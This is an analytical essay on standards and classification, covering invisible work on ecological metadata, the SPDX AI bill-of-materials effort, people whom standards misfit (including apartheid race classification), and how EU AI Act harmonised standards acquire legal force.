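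The researchers took part in the work they studied. One of them, Karen Baker, was the information manager for both of their fieldwork sites. They helped to organise a workshop, drew diagrams that presented the managers' work as part of developing the standard, and wrote papers with the people they were studying. Millerand and colleagues acknowledge that they helped to shape the managers' version of events. Their involvement let them see work that an outsider might have missed, but it also gave them a stake in the result. The surveys make their main finding more credible, since the network's own coordinators ran two of them and still found that many descriptions were incomplete.

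The developers of Ecological Metadata Language (EML) created the language for describing ecological data that they had set out to create. But a network that considers a standard finished once it is adopted will spend most of its money on writing it. This happened with EML, and the sites received little extra funding to put it into practice.

### The dilemma of visibility

If nobody sees a person's work, nobody is likely to pay for it, but if managers can see it, they can also measure and police it. The worm biologists who doubted that building shared tools would help anyone's career faced the first problem. Star and Lampland point out that promotion committees often do not know how to judge work that does not end in a book or journal article. The second problem is one reason workers may prefer to keep quiet about how they get things done. Star and Strauss credit the anthropologist Lucy Suchman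 with a careful account of this trade-off, in which visibility can bring recognition and protect people from exploitation but can also make surveillance easier and add to the burden of reporting and communication.

Bowker and Star therefore think the designers of a classification make a political choice when they decide how finely to describe someone's work. In *Sorting Things Out* they suggest that an ideal scheme would reveal work that people wrongly overlook but leave room for judgement that is better left undescribed. For instance, a nursing record might state that a nurse prepared a patient for bad news without prescribing how long it should take or what she should say. Star and Strauss likewise accept that designers of computer systems should often leave some behind-the-scenes work unspecified.

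This is sensible advice, but it assumes that whoever writes the description can control what other people do with it. The Iowa team could leave the details of a task out of its list, but it could not stop a hospital from timing the task. It is also hard to say who should decide which work is wrongly invisible. Nurses, managers and patients may want to know different things. A patient who has been harmed, for example, may have good reason to want a record of something a nurse would rather leave to discretion.

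In the EML case, the managers' work did become visible. The standard's developers added the managers to the official credits and, by 2005, recognised them as co-developers. A new permanent committee, with equal numbers of managers and scientists, advised the network on its data. The managers also wrote a best-practice guide that divided the work into five stages, and many of them used it.

But reviewers began to use best practice as a criterion when deciding a site's funding, and the managers could now be evaluated on their part in implementing the standard. They received no extra resources for the work they did for the whole network, and most scientists still thought of them as support staff. The developers judged the guide too specific to the network to include in EML's own documentation.

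The managers therefore got recognition and more scrutiny, but not more money. Visibility does not bring pay unless someone with a budget acts on it, while scrutiny can follow much more easily because a reviewer only needs a document to check against. The managers did benefit in that responsibility for delays shifted from each of them personally to the site as a whole. They had also written the guide themselves, so reviewers judged sites by criteria from people who knew the work, which was better than using someone else's list. This suggests that Bowker and Star's question about how much detail to include should be asked together with who writes the description and who pays for the work it describes.

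### Writing a bill of materials for AI

In manufacturing, a bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. Software companies use similar lists to check, for example, whether a program contains a component with a known security flaw. An open-source community at the Linux Foundation developed SPDX, a standard format for these lists, which ISO and IEC then published as an international standard in 2021. SPDX had no good way to describe the models and datasets in an AI system. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports how a working group extended it to cover them.

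The group formed in 2021 and held one-hour online meetings that anyone could join. By May 2024 it had met 82 times, and 92 people had taken part, including researchers, developers, product managers and lawyers. Only 20 attended more than six meetings. Members first collected possible fields for the list, such as a model's training data, its known biases and the energy it used. They compared these with existing forms for documenting AI and considered 103 candidates in all. Rajbahadur and colleagues put the final number at 36, though the 20 fields they count for models and 18 for datasets add up to 38. Eleven of the fields were required.

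Members also presented drafts at conferences and to other standards groups, and changed the text in response. When someone at a meeting in Vancouver asked whether people could search the energy-use field, they replaced its free text with structured data. From May 2023 they published two trial versions for comment. Members and outsiders proposed 20 changes to the AI parts, and the group accepted 16. The group also had to agree on each change to the underlying data model with the technical team responsible for SPDX as a whole. The finished version came out in April 2024.

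#### Disputes and departures

The group made decisions by consensus, but members constantly disagreed. People kept proposing to add, remove or reword fields, often for reasons that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe as vague or narrow. The group therefore accepted a field only if it was relevant to the list's purpose, the information could be represented, and members agreed that it was necessary. This led to a single field for known biases instead of a list of every possible kind. Practitioners had objected to early drafts that asked for too much, since most organisations do not keep such detailed records. A full record for a self-driving car could run to several gigabytes.

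Several members who had done much of the early drafting also dropped out when their employers' priorities changed, leaving important work unfinished. The group then set up a rotating core team with the authority to make decisions. This kept the project going, but it made an open group of 92 participants depend on far fewer people.

Rajbahadur and colleagues took part in the process they describe, so they know which jobs it involved, including the unglamorous ones, and how the group tried to solve its problems. The group has published recordings of its meetings since April 2022, so other researchers can check many of the details. But the report does not include the views of people who left or whose proposals failed, and they might not agree that their reasons were vague. The claim that clear criteria reduced friction is based on the impressions of those who stayed, with no similar group for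 comparison. Rajbahadur and colleagues also say they only later came to describe the project as "action research", a method in which researchers try to solve a practical problem and learn from the attempt, so the neat cycle of planning, acting and reflecting in their paper is partly hindsight.

#### Hours and costs

The report gives no total for hours or costs, but the attendance figures can be used to set limits on the time spent in meetings. The 72 less frequent participants each attended between one and six meetings, and the other 20 each attended between seven and 82. If each meeting lasted an hour and everyone stayed to the end, together they spent at least 212 hours in meetings (72 × 1 + 20 × 7) and at most 2,072 (72 × 6 + 20 × 82). The upper figure is a little more than one person's working year. Neither total includes time spent on drafting, reviewing changes, preparing talks or coordinating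 with the rest of SPDX, which may well have taken longer than the meetings.

Little is known about who paid for this time. Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge a grant from the public funder Research Ireland that made one member's participation possible. They describe the people who create such standards as volunteers, but the departures suggest that employers were in effect paying for some of them and could withdraw that support. ISO's committees depend on employers in the same way, though this group had no membership fees or national delegations. A single case cannot show how much time a typical expert on an AI committee spends, particularly in a formal body such as IEEE, where a standard usually takes 18 to 48 months, according to Rajbahadur and colleagues.

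#### Filling in the list

The report contains less about the people who will have to use the standard. A team at a large multinational software company tested it between June and September 2024 and found that it had a place for all the information in the company's internal ethics and legal checklists. They also tried to complete the list automatically for AI models from other suppliers, using public websites and databases, and could fill in 40 per cent of the fields. Someone would have to find the rest by hand, and some of it may not be available. Even the creators of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known image datasets, did not fully disclose where their data came from.

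The working group also interviewed ten outside practitioners. One of them, a machine-learning engineer at a start-up, said that "we usually deprioritize documentation", but described spending a lot of time explaining systems to colleagues because nobody had written anything down. A standard list could save some of that time. But a company that adopts one without giving anyone time to complete it will put its engineers in much the same position as the ecologists' information managers.

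Maintenance started almost at once. The group had designed its fields mainly for AI systems with fixed datasets and predictable life cycles, but companies were already moving to large general-purpose models that other firms adapt and connect to tools. By 2025, members were preparing a new version with fields for agents, prompts used to generate data, and changes made to a model after its release. Companies that had just learned to fill in the first version would have to update their records and software to match.

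## People and cases a standard does not fit

When AI agents did not fit the fields of the new bill of materials, the group that had written the standard could start work on another version. Most people whom a standard does not fit cannot revise it, so they put up with it, go elsewhere or find a way round it. Star described doing all three in an essay about being allergic to onions, published in Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991).

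### A hamburger without onions

Raw or partly cooked onions gave Star stomach pain and nausea that could last for hours. Late for a meeting, she ordered a hamburger with no onions at a McDonald's. The people around her got their food almost at once, but she waited 45 minutes. Some months later she made the same request at another branch, and her companions had finished eating before her hamburger came. On her next visit to a fast-food restaurant, she ordered what everyone else did and scraped the onions off with an extra plastic knife.

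McDonald's is fast and cheap because it makes only a few things, the same way each time. Suppose this saves 999 customers ten minutes each but delays one customer, who is allergic to onions, by 40 minutes. The net saving is 9,950 minutes, so the standard hamburger looks like a great success, and the total doesn't show that one person lost time. Once that person starts scraping off the onions, the delay disappears too. The till records an ordinary sale, but the customer is now doing extra work that no manager times.

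Star had similar trouble in all kinds of restaurants. She estimated that when she asked for no onions, she got them anyway about four times out of five, and she often spent half a meal picking out slivers. Restaurants did cater for vegetarians, heart patients and Orthodox Jews, who were numerous or visible enough to count as a market. She thought it would be silly to do the same for onion allergies. Her point was that a group's size affects whether a business adapts to its members or leaves them to adapt.

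Economists describe how people benefit from joining a large network. Star adds that "a stabilized network is only stable for some". Most McDonald's customers can rely on finding the same meal in every branch, but for her the chain was a source of "chaos and trouble". Latour had written that an automatic door-closer works well if one sets aside maintenance and the few groups of people it discriminates against. Star saw no reason to set them aside and preferred to begin by asking who benefits.

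She also doubted that more options would solve the problem completely. McDonald's might add a kosher kitchen, organic farms and free lunches for the poor, and still lose a customer who had just joined a league to protect small family businesses. People belong to many groups at once and keep joining new ones, so no list of special needs is ever complete.

### Five features of standards

Star and Lampland's "Reckoning with Standards" lists five features that standards share, including that they are *nested*, like Russian dolls. Its example is the tax preparer's rigid electronic calendar, which required a phone number. Clients needed an appointment because the tax code was so complex that most middle-class Americans paid $300 to $1,000 for help with their returns. A homeless person without a phone may also owe tax and need help, so this trivial rule could make it harder to meet a serious legal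 duty.

Standards are also unevenly distributed. Most schoolchildren in Western countries have to take standardised tests, but some very rich families avoid them by using private tutors or elite boarding schools, and some of the poorest children leave school. White (2017) applies the same idea to access to care in *Rethinking the Spaces of Standardisation through the Concept of Site*. Very poor people often cannot get the quality of care that very rich people take for granted.

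Standards are relative to communities of practice, so "one person's well-fitting standard may be another's impossible nightmare". For instance, the unit dictionary in the Ecological Metadata Language worked well for physical measurements but had no place for a sea-grass researcher's "leaves per short shoot".

Standards are increasingly linked across organisations, countries and technical systems. A supermarket label may warn that a food comes from a factory that also handles nuts, and a number on a piece of fruit may refer to a particular farm or harvest. These links protect shoppers with allergies, but they also let a mistake in one organisation's records mislead people in many others.

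Finally, standards *carry ethics and values*. Star and Lampland's example is again school tests, but Star (2010) gives a clearer one in *Residual Categories*. Forms for people who wanted to settle in the United States asked whether they were alcoholics and whether they had ever sold their bodies for profit. Star traces these questions to the early twentieth century, when eugenicists who wanted to keep "undesirables" out of the population influenced the new immigration service. Eugenics had been out of favour among scientists since the Nazi era, but the questions were still on the forms when she wrote.

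### Residual categories and torque

A residual category, such as "other" or "none of the above", holds whatever a classification scheme has no place for. Some schemes have formal rules for these categories. In the official classification of occupations for Australia and New Zealand, codes ending in "99" mean "not elsewhere classified". According to the official description, which Star quotes, the classification had 77 such categories, for jobs that too few people did to justify their own headings. She remarks that this rule would put "prime minister" in a residual category. A classification of diseases that followed the same rule would hide a case of bubonic plague, even though a single case needs urgent attention.

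People in a residual category may have nothing in common except that they did not fit any other category. If an interviewer marks an answer as "incoherent", the person may have Alzheimer's disease, speak another language or be tired of surveys. Anyone who later reads the data cannot tell which.

Star's main example is the early history of AIDS. In the late 1970s a rare cancer, previously found mainly in elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent, began to appear in young men in San Francisco. Most of the patients seemed to be gay, and an early name for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency". People who had caught it from blood transfusions or as health workers did not fit this name, and their cases remained unexplained for several years. Most officials also took years to recognise that bisexual men were infecting their wives and girlfriends. The name was not the only cause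 of these delays, since doctors had no blood marker for the disease until 1985, but it implied to women at risk that the disease did not concern them.

A record can also put someone in a category that does not fit. Star met a homeless man in San Diego who sold his HIV drugs to buy food. He appeared in public health statistics as receiving treatment, much as the tax preparer's client appeared in the calendar as having a phone.

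Bowker and Star use "torque" for the way a classification can twist a person's life when it does not match their history, location or group memberships. Unlike someone in a residual category, who has no proper place in the scheme, someone under torque may have a very definite place that conflicts with the rest of their life. The strain often grows over time, because lives and classifications change at different speeds. They see it in tuberculosis patients, whose lives were on hold while they waited and bargained for a new classification. Bowker and Star's most detailed example is South Africa under apartheid.

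### Race classification under apartheid

South Africa already had racist laws when the National Party came to power in 1948, but the new government made them far more detailed. In 1950 the Population Registration Act required officials to assign everyone to a race, and the Group Areas Act used these classifications to determine where people could live and work. The official groups were Europeans, Asiatics, "coloured" people of mixed race, and "natives" or Bantu, with eight subgroups. Other laws tied a person's race to voting, schooling, marriage and even which ambulance could pick them up.

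Black South Africans over 16 had to carry a passbook recording their jobs, taxes and other details. Bowker and Star retell the story of an illiterate man in Natal whom the police arrested for removing pages from his book. He could not pay the fine, went to jail, and then could not find work because he had a criminal record. A friend eventually discovered that the printer had left out pages 33 to 48 and put in pages 49 to 64 twice. The man had to appeal to the Supreme Court to clear his name.

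#### The criteria

The South African government wanted every person to belong to exactly one race, but nobody could define the races. Officials began classifying people from the 1951 census. In doubtful cases they went by appearance and by "general acceptance and repute", meaning the race that other people took someone to be. At first they did not use ancestry. Bowker and Star presume this was because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable black African ancestors.

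Under the test of acceptance, David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, received a white identity card. His neighbours in a white part of Durban had sworn that they accepted him as white, probably in part as a protest. The government was outraged and had the law changed so that officials would classify each person by the descent that person stated.

Bowker and Star distinguish two ways of classifying that apartheid's system of racial classification mixed together. In an "Aristotelian" classification, fixed criteria determine whether something belongs. In a "prototypical" one, people judge how closely it resembles a typical example, as a tram conductor did when deciding at a glance who could board. The government claimed to have fixed criteria, but its officials mostly relied on resemblance. They had a great deal of power because they could use whichever method suited them in a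 given case.

#### Reclassification

People who disagreed with their classification had thirty days to object. A local board heard the case in secret, and its decision could be appealed as far as the Supreme Court. The average wait was fourteen months. While they waited, some families taught their children at home by correspondence, because attending a coloured school could count as evidence that a child was coloured.

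Officials examined applicants' skin, hair and bone structure, and reportedly felt their earlobes, on the theory that black people's were softer. They asked some applicants whether they slept on the floor or in a bed. Many people remembered the "pencil test", in which an official put a pencil in someone's hair and told them to bend down. If the pencil stayed in place, the person could not be classified as coloured and remained classified as black.

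About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. By May 1956 officials had dealt with 18,469 cases in which someone had disputed the race a person claimed. They classified 1,182 of these people (about 6 per cent) as white, 9,642 as coloured and 7,645 as Bantu.

In 1968, officials reclassified 91 people from coloured to white and 136 from Bantu to coloured, all at their own request. They reclassified another 38 people in the opposite direction, from white to coloured or from coloured to Bantu, and only four of them had asked for the change. Officials could reopen a case at any time, often after a tip from an informer.

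In ten reported appeals on the merits of a reclassification, the court upheld the board's decision only once. Reported cases are unlikely to be typical, but these suggest that some families lived with a classification they could have overturned if they had had the money to appeal.

#### What happened to families

In one family, officials classified one twin as coloured and the other as African. A child with an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area, then receive an African identity card at 16 and have to leave home. Some light-skinned people from coloured families lived as white. Their darker relatives became known as "window lookers" because they stared into shop windows to avoid greeting them in the street.

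In 1961, officials classified a family in Cape Town as coloured, and the family spent years trying to change the decision. The eldest daughter postponed her marriage to a white man, and her sister had to leave a white school and studied by correspondence for eight years. The family agreed to kill themselves if they failed. A stranger who read about them in a newspaper lent them 500 rand for an appeal, which they won.

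Sandra Laing grew up with white parents, who sent her to a white boarding school. When she was ten, the school expelled her because of her dark skin, and officials reclassified her as coloured. She could then legally live with her family only if they registered her as a servant. Her parents did not explain what was happening, and on school days she put on her uniform and waited at home. After two years of appeals, she was officially white again, but other white parents still did not want her in their children's school. She later lived with a black man and applied to be reclassified again so they could live together legally.

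Bowker and Star took these stories mainly from newspapers and from reports by the South African Institute of Race Relations, and they chose some of the most extreme. The stories are good evidence of what the system could do to people who fell between its categories, but not of how often this happened. They also leave out most of the harm, because most of apartheid's victims were black South Africans whose classification nobody disputed.

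### Whether standards distribute harm

Star and her colleagues draw a general lesson from cases as different as onions and apartheid. Put formally, it runs:

1. No standard fits every person or case to which people apply it.
2. Those it does not fit have to do extra work, change how they live or go without, while others enjoy the benefits.
3. Who fits depends partly on choices that could have been different, and large or powerful groups have more influence over those choices.
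4. People who write or enforce a standard therefore help to decide who bears its costs.

The view that no standard fits every person or case has wide support. Jackson and Barbrow (2015), who study ecological research, refer to the "holes and gaps that real-world standards inevitably leave". Bowker and Star write that every standard "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they call "not bad, but dangerous".

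Exclusion alone is not a fault in a standard, because every rule excludes someone. A rule that only qualified surgeons may operate excludes nearly everyone, and patients are glad of it. Bowker and Star accept this, since they describe the silencing of some views as inescapable, but their argument still needs a test for which exclusions are unjustified. We can judge an exclusion by how much it harms people, whether they can avoid it, and whether it serves the standard's purpose. The rule about surgeons passes this test easily, but the compulsory phone number fails because the office could have made the appointment without one.

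This test also helps with an awkward passage in Star's essay, where she places her "small pains with onions" on a continuum with the exclusion of people in wheelchairs. The comparison works as a description of the cause, since in both cases someone designed for a typical person, but it works less well as a measure of harm. Star could eat somewhere else or scrape off the onions with a plastic knife, but a wheelchair user cannot remove a flight of stairs. Star acknowledges that wheelchair users' suffering is "much more serious and total".

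Another objection is that people with little money or power often suffer more when there is no standard. A rich tenant can pay an expert to check the wiring in a flat, but a poor one depends on the building code. Such people can also depend on a crude classification. In the mid-1990s some Americans campaigned for a census that would let people of mixed ancestry record more than one race instead of choosing one or ticking "other". Many civil rights groups opposed the change, arguing that racism against people with any black African ancestry was real whatever the science of race, and that black Americans could lose resources if fewer people were recorded as black. In October 1997 the government decided to let people tick several boxes but did not add a "multiracial" one.

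Rules meant to protect a group can also fail to fit some of its members. Bowker and Star describe laws in New Mexico that protect Native American artists from imitators by restricting who can sell "genuine Indian art". A registered member of a tribe from another state can sell it without knowing anything about local traditions, but a lifelong resident whose tribe the government does not recognise cannot.

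Star and her colleagues do not claim that people would be better off without standards. Star says explicitly that standards are not useless, and Star and Lampland oppose society's infatuation with standardising rather than standardising itself. Their conclusion still holds when the lack of a standard causes harm, because people who decide not to write a safety rule also help to determine who gets hurt. But showing that a standard harms some people does not show that they, or anyone else, would be better off without it.

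A more serious objection to the apartheid example is that the harm came from the state. The Population Registration Act was a statute backed by police and prisons, not a voluntary document that a committee had agreed on. An official label would have done far less damage without the laws that tied housing, schools and marriage to race. Sandra Laing's second exclusion did not depend on her classification, since white parents rejected her when she was legally white.

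This is partly right, since the suffering of people who fitted their category shows that misfit was not the main source of harm. Still, officials could not have segregated millions of strangers without some way of deciding who belonged where, and the details of the scheme affected which people lost their homes or schools. McDonald's, by contrast, could not coerce Star, and she suffered only a slow lunch. Insurance in the 1980s lies between these cases. American insurers could not legally refuse men for being gay, but according to Star they could use age, marital status and neighbourhood to turn down single men in gay areas. No police were involved, but a man without health insurance could be harmed much more than Star was at McDonald's.

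These cases suggest that a standard's categories influence who bears its burden, but the severity of that burden depends more on the consequences other people attach to the categories and how easily someone can escape them. A voluntary standard can therefore affect people much more if a government or a dominant company starts to require it, even if its text stays the same.

Timmermans and Epstein reject the idea that standards are inherently good or bad. They want researchers to establish the particular effects of each one, including those that nobody intended. Researchers therefore have to find the people whom a standard does not fit and compare how they fare under the standard and under whatever would replace it. For example, a standardised school test may be unfair to a pupil who works well but slowly. If the school relied on teachers' recommendations instead, the same pupil might do better,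 or might lose a place to someone whose parents know the head teacher.

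## How a European AI standard acquires legal force

How much a standard affects people depends heavily on the consequences that others attach to it. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, authorities presume that a company following a standard for high-risk AI has met the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" makes following the standard the safest way to comply with the Act, although doing so is voluntary. A standard gains this legal effect only after a process involving legislators, the European Commission and national standards bodies.

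### The law and the request

Since 1985, EU legislators have often limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products, as well as systems used in areas such as hiring and law enforcement. Article 15, for instance, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify what share of tumours a medical system must detect, or on which test images. A standard can at least specify how to measure and report accuracy.

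The European Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which can refuse it. For the AI Act, it sent a first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. It later replaced that request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which covers the same ten areas but reflects the final text of the Act.

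The table lists these areas beside the standards and drafts whose titles match them. The standards and drafts are listed in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards body issued in July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Area in the request | Standard or draft |
|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | prEN 18284, and prEN 18283 on bias |
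| Record-keeping through logs | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency and information for users | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision |
| Robustness | None with this title |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 |

The data sheet lists only major projects, so a document with a different title may deal with robustness.

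The request also requires standards to include, where applicable, objectively verifiable criteria and testing methods. Each standard must state which of the Act's requirements it covers, and how fully. CEN and CENELEC may reuse international standards only if these are compatible with the Act's definitions and aims. The Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the quality management standard on those grounds.

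The request does not cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission instead refers developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

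### Drafting, comment and vote

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 experts take part, the largest membership of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee. In November 2025, Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 standards that the committee had published or was developing, 31 of them meant to become harmonised standards. The standards outnumber the areas in the request because one area can need several. For example, a general standard on accuracy would not explain how to test both a translation program and a camera that recognises faces.

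When a working group finishes a draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. Anyone can comment, but only through a national standards body. The committee then revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.

According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that urgently needed AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry-stage vote was positive. This saves time, but national bodies can no longer reject a text after the committee has changed it in response to comments. The quality management standard, EN 18286, did go to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

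CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July and announced its publication at the end of the month. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, but a company that followed it in August had no more legal protection than one that had written its own rules. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the European organisations could in theory adopt a standard that was "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", but it would have no special legal status until the Commission accepted it.

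### Assessment, citation and presumption

The Commission compares the finished standard with the request and the Act. It can hire outside consultants to do this, but for AI it has decided to use its own staff in the Joint Research Centre and the AI Office, which supervises the Act's implementation. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explains that these staff will use the consultants' checklist. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should contain no interpretation of the law, and its requirements should concern the product, not the manufacturer or its competence.

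The last criterion fits EN 18286 awkwardly because a quality management standard covers how a company runs itself. The difficulty comes from Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision and publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union, where EU laws appear. This publication gives the standard its legal effect. Digital Policy Alert records that Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites EN 18286:2026, appeared in the Journal on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

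Even after a standard has been cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it does not fully meet the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission's published answers to questions about AI standards. Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and an authority doubts that its logs meet the Act's record-keeping requirement. If the company has followed a cited standard on logging, the authority has to show that the system breaks the law anyway. Without such a standard, the company has to show that its own method is good enough.

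The authorities can still rebut the presumption, and it covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Because EN 18286 is the only cited standard, the company can rely on the presumption for its quality management system but not for the AI system's training data, accuracy or human oversight. The EU has therefore given legal force to a rule about how the company organises its work before any rule about how well the AI system treats applicants.

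### Why companies are likely to follow a voluntary standard

A company can ignore the harmonised standards and meet the Act's requirements in its own way. It would have to work out what a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" means for its product, gather evidence and hope the authorities agree. If they disagreed after the product was on sale, the company might have to redesign or withdraw it. Buying and following a standard will usually be cheaper than taking that risk.

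Article 43 of the Act gives makers of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a further reason to apply harmonised standards. If they fully apply those standards, or a substitute that the Commission has written, they can assess their own product. Otherwise they must pay an independent body to examine it.

One company's choice also affects others. Once auditors, consultants and large customers have learned a cited standard, a supplier that uses a different method has to explain that method to each of them. The QWERTY keyboard spread among typists and offices in much the same way.

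These are predictions based on incentives. The duties for high-risk systems have not started, so nobody can yet count how many companies follow the standards and how many use their own methods. A large developer with its own lawyers and testing laboratory could defend an unusual approach, but a start-up with ten employees probably could not, so in practice it may have to follow the standard.

### The *James Elliott* ruling

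On 27 October 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* that it could interpret a harmonised standard, as it interprets EU legislation, because such a standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. The case began with an Irish builder's complaint about defective crushed rock, and an Irish court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court pointed out that the Commission controls the process. The Commission must subject the European organisations' work to "detailed monitoring" and check that the final drafts comply with its request and the law before it publishes a reference to them.

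The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory relied on this ruling when it complained to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards. The European Commission had told the group in January 2025 that it was not responsible for their technical content. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. But it maintained that it had no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and fits the law.

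This line is easy to draw for a screw thread, because the legislator cares whether the joint is safe, not what angle the thread has. It is harder to draw for AI, where a standard's choice of bias test, for example, affects how much protection a job applicant gets. The Commission could not judge whether that protection is adequate without judging the standard's technical content.

The Commission says it improved its procedures after the ruling. It revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for the officials who check standards, and moved the references from the notices part of the Official Journal to the legislation part. It also lists its handbook on standardisation, the Vademecum, among these improvements, although the handbook dates from October 2015, a year before the ruling.

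#### Observers and the review of February 2025

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit responsible for regulation and compliance. They attend meetings at every level, from the full committee to small task groups, and explain what the Act requires. They cannot vote, and the Commission says they do not draft the standards.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards worked together, and their structure and scope. The Commission gives no examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether the requirements were too vague to test or so detailed that they suited only certain products.

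The second problem matters to companies because they will have to use several standards at once. A provider might identify a risk under one standard, record it under another and assign someone to watch for it under a third. JTC 21 is preparing a guide, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, to explain how the standards relate to each other and to the Act. It will contain no requirements and will not give a presumption of conformity.

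The review gave the committee a chance to correct its drafts before the formal assessment. The Commission says that when it relied on outside consultants, quality problems often led to rejections or further revisions after a standard was finished. Early comments can prevent this, but they also give the Commission more influence over the text.

### How far the Commission steers the work

Hennessy and Mügge examine this influence and argue that the EU faces a dilemma. It needs standards bodies because they have technical expertise and can update a standard more easily than legislators can amend a law. But the AI standards involve political choices, such as how much bias is acceptable, and the EU wants to keep control of those.

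Hennessy and Mügge compare the EU's dealings with CEN-CENELEC, ETSI, and ISO and IEC. They draw on research about two ways of governing through other organisations. In delegation, a public authority grants another body the power to do a task and can take that power back. In orchestration, it enlists a body whose authority comes from elsewhere, so it can only persuade or reward that body, or withdraw its support. Hennessy and Mügge treat these as the ends of a scale, because real relationships often mix the two.

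The European standards organisations come closer to exercising delegated power than ISO and IEC do. An EU regulation gives them their special role, they receive EU funding, and their standards for the AI Act have no legal effect without the Commission's approval. ISO and IEC get their authority from members around the world. The Commission can send experts to their meetings, endorse their standards, or refuse to accept one for the AI Act, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001, but it cannot set deadlines for them.

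Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has more ways to influence standards than its reputation for lagging behind the United States and China suggests. They find that its intervention in AI has been exceptional, as the EU itself admits, and that officials have taken an active part in working groups, especially on fundamental rights. They also warn that heavy use of these tactics could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole. Companies and experts may be less willing to seek consensus if they think the Commission will decide the outcome.

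The study is based on more than fifty documents and ten interviews held between October 2024 and March 2025. Hennessy and Mügge chose interviewees largely because they were available, and the interviews were off the record, so other researchers cannot check what the interviewees said. However, the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman is good independent evidence for the main point. It confirms that the Commission was closely involved in meetings, reviewed drafts and decided to assess the finished standards in-house.

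The Commission and the two researchers disagree more about how to describe what officials do than about what they do. An observer who explains the Act is not drafting the standard, but the experts in the room know that the observer's colleagues will later decide whether to cite it, so they have good reason to treat the explanation as an instruction. The Commission can therefore shape the technical content without writing any of it, perhaps just by warning that a clause would fail the assessment.

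### Missed deadlines

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC about 23 months, until April 2025. In September 2024 they told the Commission that the work was significantly behind schedule, and they missed the deadline.

The second request, dated 23 June 2025, set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. It required progress reports every three months, so the first regular report would have been due after the deadline. CEN and CENELEC missed this date too. In September 2025 the committee gave member states a presentation, published as Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). *Standards in support of AI Act* gives the new deadline as August 2026, but the deadline is August 2025 in both the request and European Parliament Research. The presentation correctly forecast the first standards for the second half of 2026.

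Meanwhile, the duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to comply without a single cited standard. Parliament and the member states therefore amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment is dated 8 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun.

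The duties for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI built into listed products, which other EU safety laws already regulate, start on 2 August 2028. One official reason legislators changed the dates in the statute was that committees had not finished drafting the standards. This fits Star and Ruhleder's observation that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down.

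On 21 October 2026, European Parliament Research reported that EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act and that the rest were still in development. Some were well advanced, and CEN's drafts on cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*, 2026) and logging (*prEN 18229-1*, 2026) were on sale in editions dated July 2026. In November the European Ombudsman was still pressing the Commission to be more open about how the standards were being developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

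The second request expires on 28 February 2027. Unless the committee finishes the other standards by then, the Commission will have to extend the request or issue a third one.

#### Why the work took so long

The committee's presentation attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject and the lack of earlier standards of this kind. It also cites the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the people responsible for the delay.

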